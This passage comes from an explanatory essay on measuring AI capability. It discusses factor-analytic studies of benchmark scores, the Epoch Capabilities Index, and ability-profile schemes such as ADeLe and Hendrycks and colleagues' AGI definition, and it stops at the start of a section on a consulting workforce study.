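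This pattern doesn't show what causes it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of the scores, from *psychological g*, a capacity inside people that makes them do well on all the tests. Psychometric g is like a stock index, which rises when most shares rise but doesn't cause them to rise.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed a way for g to arise without any general capacity. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the human figure, even though no ability is used in every test.

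An employer who only wants to predict how applicants will do on other tests can use g whether one capacity drives all the scores or the scores merely overlap. Developers of AI systems need to know which is true, because they change their models all the time. If one capacity drives all the scores, training that improves it will raise all of them. Otherwise, training for one test may leave most of the other scores unchanged.

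### How many factors researchers have found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56. They needed three factors, which together accounted for about 82 percent of the variance:

- comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising a news article (33 percent)
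- language modelling, meaning how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (31 percent)
- reasoning, such as solving mathematics problems or continuing patterns (17 percent)

The three factors were positively correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. But a single factor cannot explain why instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). With only 29 models, the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, so Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples. They again found three factors, with broadly the same tasks in each.

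Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from the online repository Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, which made it stronger than the one psychologists find in humans.

Ilić and Gignac had predicted a general factor above four narrower ones, for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that model produced impossible values. The model that fitted had one general factor and a single smaller one for reading and knowledge combined, and it fitted only after they allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

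In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They saw this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds one large component in AI test scores and perhaps a second. The first captures about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, from graduate-level science to programming. The second is only borderline significant. It gives high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works in a simulated company, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The author couldn't interpret this pattern until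 a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which can make the shared pattern look stronger.

Krakauer used models released between 2019 and 2025 to examine whether the general factor was changing. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. The figure was 80 percent for the following six months and 64 percent for models released after that, by which time systems that reason at length before answering had appeared. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. Until early 2024 all the large developers were building bigger versions of the same design, and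 then their methods diverged.

This is plausible, but the 92 percent comes from eight models and the 64 percent from four. Krakauer acknowledges that four models on four benchmarks are too few for a significance test. One unusual model could change the percentage a lot in a sample that small.

Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the first component. On five benchmarks and 19 models, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a trade-off in which models gain one capability at the expense of another. But much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the overall level, since a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests of equal weight and equal remaining variance, the remaining correlations would average exactly −0.25 even if there were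 no trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there is some structure beyond the general factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to turn this shared variation into a scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI can also compare models that took different tests. This is useful because new benchmarks replace old ones that have become too easy, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale with a method similar to *item response theory*, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

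Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. In this formula, the log-odds of the expected score equal α(C − D). These are the same log-odds as in the previous section, except that they are scaled by a different α for each benchmark.

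Epoch AI estimates that ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which gives α(C − D) = 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97 and an expected score of 72 percent. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score on it is 59 percent. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

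The definition is circular. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. This need not be a flaw, since chess ratings are also circular, with each player's rating depending on the opponents' ratings. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using the benchmarks that several models have in common to put them on one scale. It then fixes the numbers on that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

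Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 by 24 points, more than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given the slopes and difficulties above, a model at 174 should score 91 percent on WeirdML and 99.8 percent on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can hardly distinguish it from a stronger model.

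Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless and recommends comparing models with each other, as one compares IQ scores, so these figures don't mean that Fable 5.2 is 16 percent more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI treats a ten-point step as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the equal steps come from the statistical model's assumptions.

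The single number also hides some differences between models, so Epoch AI calculates separate values for mathematics and software engineering. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics scores expected of a typical model with 160 overall. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports the pattern behind "Claudiness" in most generations of Claude. The deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since it was no more than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

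### What could produce the general factor

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs results on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

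The article takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries are further evidence for it, although Epoch AI notes that such training may generalise well. In the contingent world, general progress can continue for as long as someone pays for it, but high scores on forty benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model will do on a task that nobody has trained it for.

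#### Progress over time

AI test scores can correlate because of when the models were released. Recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations even between unrelated abilities. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Epoch AI found that model rankings on different benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 when the two benchmarks covered different subject areas. It cites the range of release dates as a reason for caution. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, which almost any benchmark would rank in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings could vary more between benchmarks.

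Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from progress over time by subtracting from each model's scores the scores that its release date would predict. On 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it, at least on these benchmarks.

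#### Size and shared training data

Controlling for release date does not control for model size, since developers release large and small models at the same time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often just a proxy for size. When Kearns added size to the statistical model as a separate variable, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

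Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had more general ability, but they considered this expected, by analogy with research on brains. In their data, general ability had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. This leaves about 70 percent of the variance unexplained, so size alone does not account for the general factor in their sample. Size could also be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores, if larger networks learn everything better.

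The effect of training data on scores is harder to separate out. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many benchmarks cover similar material. A model that learns more from that text will do better on law, medicine and history, even if it uses no shared method of reasoning across those subjects. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and try to raise their models' scores on them, which has no close parallel in research on human intelligence.

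#### The choice of tests and models

Tests that resemble each other almost inevitably produce a strong general factor. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Three of those, covering ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they ranked the models almost identically. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac concede that this narrow selection may have inflated the factor. But they point out that even the verbal tests of a standard human intelligence scale correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, well below the 0.73 found for language models.

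Part of that difference may come from measurement. People get tired and distracted, which weakens the correlations between their scores, while a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of tests. All these studies sample language models, which developers build to do many things. A chess program would come first in chess and last in everything else, and a sample with many such specialists could show no general factor. The finding is therefore limited to general-purpose language models.

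The ADeLe Team, researchers who advocate scales with abilities defined in advance, reduce several of these objections to two preconditions for factor analysis. The tests must be diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities, and the population must be stable. Humans meet the second condition because the structure of their abilities changes little over decades, but AI systems don't because each year's models differ from the last. In the team's view, this explains why Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Epoch AI two, and a forerunner of Ilić and Gignac's study one. The ECI has the same weakness because its values depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI itself says that a model's value may shift when new results arrive for other models.

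Factor analysis requires a stable population because it works on differences between the models in a sample. It cannot detect a capability that nearly all of them have or nearly all of them lack. If every model could translate French perfectly, translation would contribute nothing to any factor, however much the models relied on it.

### One shared profile, two kinds of test-taker

The same property explains why models' scores can share a strong general factor even if their abilities are very jagged relative to humans. Suppose all models share one uneven profile and differ only in their overall level. Each scores 25 points above its own average in science, 5 points above it in programming, and 30 points below it on visual puzzles.

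| | Science | Programming | Visual puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 65 | 45 | 10 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 55 | 20 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 85 | 65 | 30 | 60 |
| Model 4 | 95 | 75 | 40 | 70 |
| Human | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

Among the four models, every correlation is exactly 1 and the first component captures 100 percent of the variance, a stronger factor than any of the studies above found. Yet Model 3, which has the same average as the human, is 45 points ahead of the human in science, 15 ahead in programming and 60 behind on the puzzles. The correlations don't reflect these gaps because the calculation subtracts each test's mean, which removes the models' shared weakness on puzzles.

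One score is enough to place a model on this scale. If a new model gets 80 in science, its level is 55, and it should get 60 in programming and 25 on the puzzles. The same rule fails for the human. The human's science score of 40 implies a level of 15, which would predict 20 in programming and less than zero on the puzzles. But the human's programming score implies a level of 45, and the puzzle score a level of 120, so no single level fits all three scores.

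Adding more humans to the sample doesn't solve the problem, even if they have a general factor. Suppose four humans also average 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each scores 20 points below their average in science, 10 below it in programming and 30 above it on the puzzles. Every correlation between tests is again 1 among these humans. But in the combined group of eight, science and puzzles correlate at −0.68, because the models do better in science than on the puzzles and the humans do the reverse. The combined group therefore has no general factor, even though each group has a perfect one. This is why psychologists who compare groups of people check for *measurement invariance*, which requires, among other things, that people at the same level have the same expected score on each test, whichever group they belong to.

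With one general factor, as in this example, models that improve by ten points a year improve by that much on every test, so a forecast of broad progress would be right. But on a scale without a ceiling, models would pass this human in science at level 15, in programming at level 45, and on the puzzles only at level 120, more than ten years after science.

Real models' profiles are only partly alike, unlike those in this invented case, but Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in the paper that reports the 75 percent factor. They adapted three neuropsychological tests and gave them to ten models and a small group of people. One test was a set of matrix puzzles, in which the solver finds the missing item in a pattern. People averaged about 81 percent in an earlier study that used images, but only 43 to 44 percent when Haznitrama and colleagues presented puzzles as strings of symbols.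 The models generally did better with text than with images.

In another test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening a box without reason. People lost points mainly because they forgot where they had looked, and they scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 in one version with images. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

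Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the test versions that were hard for people were also hard for each model. For eight of the ten models, the correlation was close to zero or negative. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as between one person and another. At most eleven people took part, so these numbers are rough. The two high correlations suggest that the models' profile is not fixed and may come to resemble the human one as models improve. A general factor would look the same whether or not this was happening.

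The ECI has the same limit. In its article on Claude's strengths, Epoch AI says that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AIs on average, not for humans. A benchmark that people find trivial can have a high difficulty rating, and Fable 5.2's score of 174 does not measure how far it is above or below a person.

The ADeLe Team calls it "inconsistent" to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. If "capabilities" means factors, this is wrong, because the example above has one factor and a great deal of jaggedness. The number of factors counts only the main ways in which the models in a sample differ from one another. By the ADeLe Team's own argument about stable populations, abilities that all the models share or all lack never show up as factors, and these abilities make every model look uneven to a human. The remark would be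 right if factors listed everything a model can do, since a system with literally one capability could not be better at some things than at others.

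## Describing AI and humans by profiles of abilities

Researchers calculate a general factor from test scores, so it changes with the models and tests in the sample. Researchers who prefer capability profiles choose the abilities in advance and measure each one separately, which gives several gaps between AI and humans instead of one. They have to decide which abilities to include, how to set levels, and which people represent the human level. The main schemes differ in these choices.

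### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

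| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
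| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

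Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 missed two of the induction points and the point for adapting to unstated rules. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and they let anyone grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Two graders may therefore reach different totals.

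GPT-5's score of 57 is the percentage of a checklist of human abilities that it completed, not its capability as a percentage of an average adult's. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a sample of people, and they describe 100 percent as the score of a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list. Someone who has forgotten calculus or can't keep a beat would score lower. Each ability is worth at most ten points, so a system that far surpasses GPT-5 in mathematics would score no higher in that subject.

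In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought an AI system was unlikely to score 100 percent within a year. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so those scores provide little information about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Some of the zeros may surprise people who use these models every day, since a chatbot can seem to remember a whole project. A model that can't store new memories can do this by rereading the project's entire history before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a *capability contortion*, in which a system uses a strength, here its working memory, to make up for a weakness. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them, but a search engine does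 not give it a lasting memory of its dealings with a user. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that mistaking such workarounds for real breadth leads to poor forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

The single percentage again depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 would score 97 percent if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, but 27 percent if only the three memory abilities did. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They also point out that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 percent despite having a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Their comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its worst part suggests using the lowest of the ten scores as the total, which would be zero for both models.

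Some conclusions don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so its total is higher under any weighting that counts all ten. A system that scored 100 percent on every ability would also meet the standard under any weighting. The weights do affect claims about how close a system is to the standard, such as the claim that GPT-5 had covered more than half the distance.

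### Percentiles and expert ratings

Google DeepMind proposed a way to grade systems in 2023. Its *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and others, described stages of progress that depended on how well a system performs, in percentiles, and on how general it is. Three years later Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, added a list of what to test. One of the authors is Shane Legg, who had earlier tried to capture intelligence in one formula. The list has eight basic faculties:

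- perception
- generation of speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the number to ten.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system's level in each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. All ten faculties would then share a common unit, but a percentile is a poor measure of how far ahead a system is once it outperforms everyone in the sample.

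In their view, a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly the average for human ability tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system just above the median in all ten would be about average in each faculty but more even across them than most people. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would come close to dominating humans on this list, which would be clear without weighting the faculties.

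The paper's three profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks inadequate for measuring real ones, and found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google announced a competition for outside researchers to design tests of five abilities.

Burnell and colleagues also treat workarounds differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. This is closer to how people use AI, but it can change what a test measures. For example, if a system may search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory for history. Burnell and colleagues let the designer of each test decide whether to allow such tools.

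The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a third scheme in June 2025. It has nine scales, each with five described levels. The scales include language, creativity, vision and two for robots. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists helped link test results to the levels. The ratings cover systems released up to the end of 2024, so they leave out most of the models that reason at length.

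Language models reached level 3 for language, for creativity, and for knowledge, learning and memory. They reached level 2 to 3 for metacognition and critical thinking, and level 2 for social interaction. An AI at level 4 of the social scale can attract a waiter's attention or judge when to interrupt a group. The human standard at the top level varies between scales. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as a human, while level 5 in creativity means matching world-class creators, so equal ratings on the two scales would not mean equal distances from an ordinary person's ability.

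A level can hide different strengths, just as an overall score does. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 in social interaction, but ChatGPT has a strong social memory and no body or identity, while AIBO has a body and basic perception but is worse at solving social problems. On the problem-solving scale, language models could handle questions in everyday language, as level 3 requires, but the problems they could solve were closer to level 1.

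### Measuring what a task demands

To predict whether a system will succeed on a particular task, one needs to know both its levels on these scales and how much of each ability the task requires. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", puts both on the same scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026.

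ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and *mind modelling*, which means working out what others believe, want or feel. Five are for knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The remaining two describe what else makes a question or problem hard, namely how unusual it is and its *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. The volume scale distinguishes a difficult sum from ten easy ones bundled into a single question.

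Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more, with three examples per level. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings closely matched the levels five people had agreed on.

This example uses two test items that Zhou and colleagues mention. The first asks what follows about A and E if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. Nothing follows, since A could lie entirely inside E or entirely outside it. The second is the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest a level of 4 in logical reasoning and 0 in mind modelling for the first item, and 4 in mind modelling and 0 in quantitative reasoning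 for the second. The model and the other numbers in this example are invented.

| Ability | Logic question | Sally-Anne test | Model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Mind modelling | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the table, the model's level is above the Sally-Anne test's demand on every scale, so the model should pass. It will probably fail the logic question, which demands 4 in logical reasoning, because its level there is only 3. Removing premises until the demand falls to 2 would test this explanation, since the model should then succeed. Adding up the demands into a single difficulty score would give 7 for both items and hide this difference.

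To find a model's level on a scale, Zhou and colleagues group items by their demand level on that scale and plot the model's success rate at each level. They leave out items that demand more on any other scale, because the model might fail those for a different reason. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the points, and the model's level is the demand at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has a level of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should solve about half of the items at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

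Llama answered 62 percent of the science items in this analysis correctly. Making 500 copies of each level-5 item would lower Llama's average to below 40 percent, but its ability level, the difficulty at which its success rate is 50 percent, would still be 4.3. This is an advantage over benchmark averages, which depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90 percent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 percent on a more demanding one. An ability level also doesn't depend on how other models perform, unlike a factor score or an Epoch Capabilities Index value.

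Zhou and colleagues intended ADeLe's scales to suit both AI and humans. They measured 15 language models but no people, so ADeLe does not yet measure the gap between the two.

### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the demand levels predict success. For each model they trained a small statistical program, called an assessor, on that model's past successes and failures. The assessor takes an item's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the probability that the model will succeed.

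They measured the forecasts by *AUROC*. Take one item that the model solved and one that it failed, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave the solved item the higher chance of success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They compared their assessor with two others that worked from the text of the question. One was a language model with extra training for the purpose, and the other used averages of numerical codes for the words. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

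| Items to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks matter most to someone who wants to use a system for new work, but they are also the weakest. The score for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard items, which is a bigger problem for stronger models.

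On Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure matches the AUROC of the forecasts for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the share of forecasts that are correct. That share can be high even for a forecaster with no skill. Because o1 solved 84 percent of all items, always predicting that it would succeed would give 84 percent correct forecasts.

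These results support describing tasks by their demands, but they are weaker evidence for the profiles themselves. The assessor learns from a model's results on items with various demands and never uses the 18 levels in the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted nearly as well as all of them. Many demands rise together because a difficult item is often difficult in several ways.

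The single score is also a weak baseline, because a model's average on a benchmark gives every item the same chance of success and so has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. A fairer baseline would combine one overall level for the model with one difficulty rating for each item, but the main comparisons do not include such a baseline. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that volume alone was very predictive, but maintains that any one scale predicts and explains much less than several. The team has an interest in the answer because it is asking other researchers to adopt ADeLe.

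### Six systems and eight abilities at work

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) used similar rubrics to find out which work suits which AI system. It started with 18 abilities that most adults share, such as planning, working memory and understanding emotions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated 19,535 benchmark items on how much of each ability they required. The models' ratings hardly agreed for two abilities, so Prunty and colleagues dropped those. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because some demands occurred together too often to separate in the results.

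Most items draw on several abilities, so a failure does not show directly which one was missing. Prunty and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the pattern of successes and failures with a statistical model. For each ability that an item requires, the model calculates a margin, the system's level minus the item's demand. It then combines the margins:

z = α − ln(average of e^(−margin))

The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and α is a constant that all the systems share. Suppose an item demands level 2 in both language and planning, and a system has level 5 in language and level 1 in planning, so its margins are 3 and −1. With α = 0, the chance of success is 42 percent. It would be 73 percent if the abilities could fully compensate for each other and 27 percent if only the weaker one counted. Strong language therefore makes up for some of the weakness in planning.

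Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated systems whose true ability levels they knew. The estimates correlated with the true levels at 0.84 on average. But the simulated systems followed the same formula that the method assumes, so the check doesn't show that real systems combine their abilities in this way.

They then profiled three Gemini models from Google and three OpenAI models. These are the average levels, along with the share of correct answers on items that required each ability:

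| Ability | Average level | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.23 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (about causes and the uses of objects) | 1.22 | 57% |
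| Object permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist) | 0.29 | 46% |

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, and their levels varied more between abilities than between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level (3.70), followed by Gemini 3 Flash (3.38), and the other four averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. The largest exception to the shared pattern was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

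This resembles the earlier invented case in which all models share one uneven profile and differ mainly in level. The shape of the profile is less certain than the table suggests. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another, so ranking the abilities by level is risky. If the raters had set the demands for object permanence too low, every system would look weak at it, and the profiles would still have the same shape. The three abilities with the lowest levels were also the hardest to separate from the others. All the tests were in text, and the systems worked without extra tools, some of which could keep track of hidden objects for them.

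The study compares AI systems with one another, not with people. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people some of the same test items, which would show whether humans have a different profile or the rubrics are stricter for some abilities.

Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to choose the abilities that mattered most for their main work activities and divide 100 points among them. The researchers used these points as weights to calculate how suitable each of six AI systems was for 18 activities, from coding to building rapport. The resulting scores rank the systems but don't give a probability of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second in all 18 activities, largely because most activities drew on the same core of knowledge, language, planning and control. An overall score would therefore have been enough to pick the best of the six for any of these activities.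 The profiles mattered more among the weaker systems. For example, GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the lower group for building rapport.

### Human abilities as divisions for machines

All these schemes take most of their abilities from research on humans, but they differ on which ones suit machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and processing speed a fifth of the total score. Zhou and colleagues leave both out because they consider them not very informative about AI systems. Burnell and colleagues include memory but do not divide it into short-term and long-term, because that division describes the human brain.

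Machines also have abilities that fit none of the human categories. People read text through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives it directly, so Burnell and colleagues added text perception to their list. They expect future systems to develop more abilities that the list doesn't cover. The same task may also require different abilities in humans and machines. According to Prunty and colleagues, human programmers rely on planning and practised skills, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. An employee's account of what programming requires may therefore be a poor guide to which AI systems will program well.

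The OECD defends comparing AI with human abilities because those abilities change little over time, while AI systems change every few months. This is a good reason to use them for measuring how far AI is from humans. A machine that detects objects by laser has an ability that people lack, but judging whether it can replace a driver still requires checking whether it detects everything a driver would see. Burnell and colleagues add that their list describes what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine can have an ability such as memory or reasoning without remembering or reasoning as humans do.

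Prunty and colleagues warn that a language model may pass tests of mind modelling because it has seen many similar ones in training. It may then fail in a new situation. Using the human name for an ability suggests that success on one task will carry over to others, but for a machine, someone has to check that it does.

In the ADeLe Team's experience, the initial list of abilities matters little, provided that researchers test how well it predicts a model's results and keep the scales that predict well. The team criticises the OECD for relying on experts to assign levels, and says that the schemes of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Google DeepMind cannot predict well because they lack general scales. On this view, "logical reasoning" is a useful heading for describing a machine if the demands under it predict the machine's failures, whatever happens inside the machine.

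Evidence can settle which abilities a profile should include, but the answer may differ between models and may change when developers train a new one. Profiles can also be used to forecast how a system will perform, though the best forecasts so far still mispredict many items on unfamiliar benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the important tasks of a job before using it there. They expect profiles to help explain why a system fails, but not to replace these tests.

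## Comparing AI and humans one task at a time

One reason to compare AI and humans only by the gap on each task is simplicity. An employer who tests an AI system on the work itself needs a standard of success, such as a tax return without errors, and a record of how well people meet it, but not a list of abilities. Another reason is that a system can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same to the person who sets them.

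### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The best-known evidence of such differences comes from a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on two kinds of work, which the firm's staff had designed to be realistic and about equally complex.

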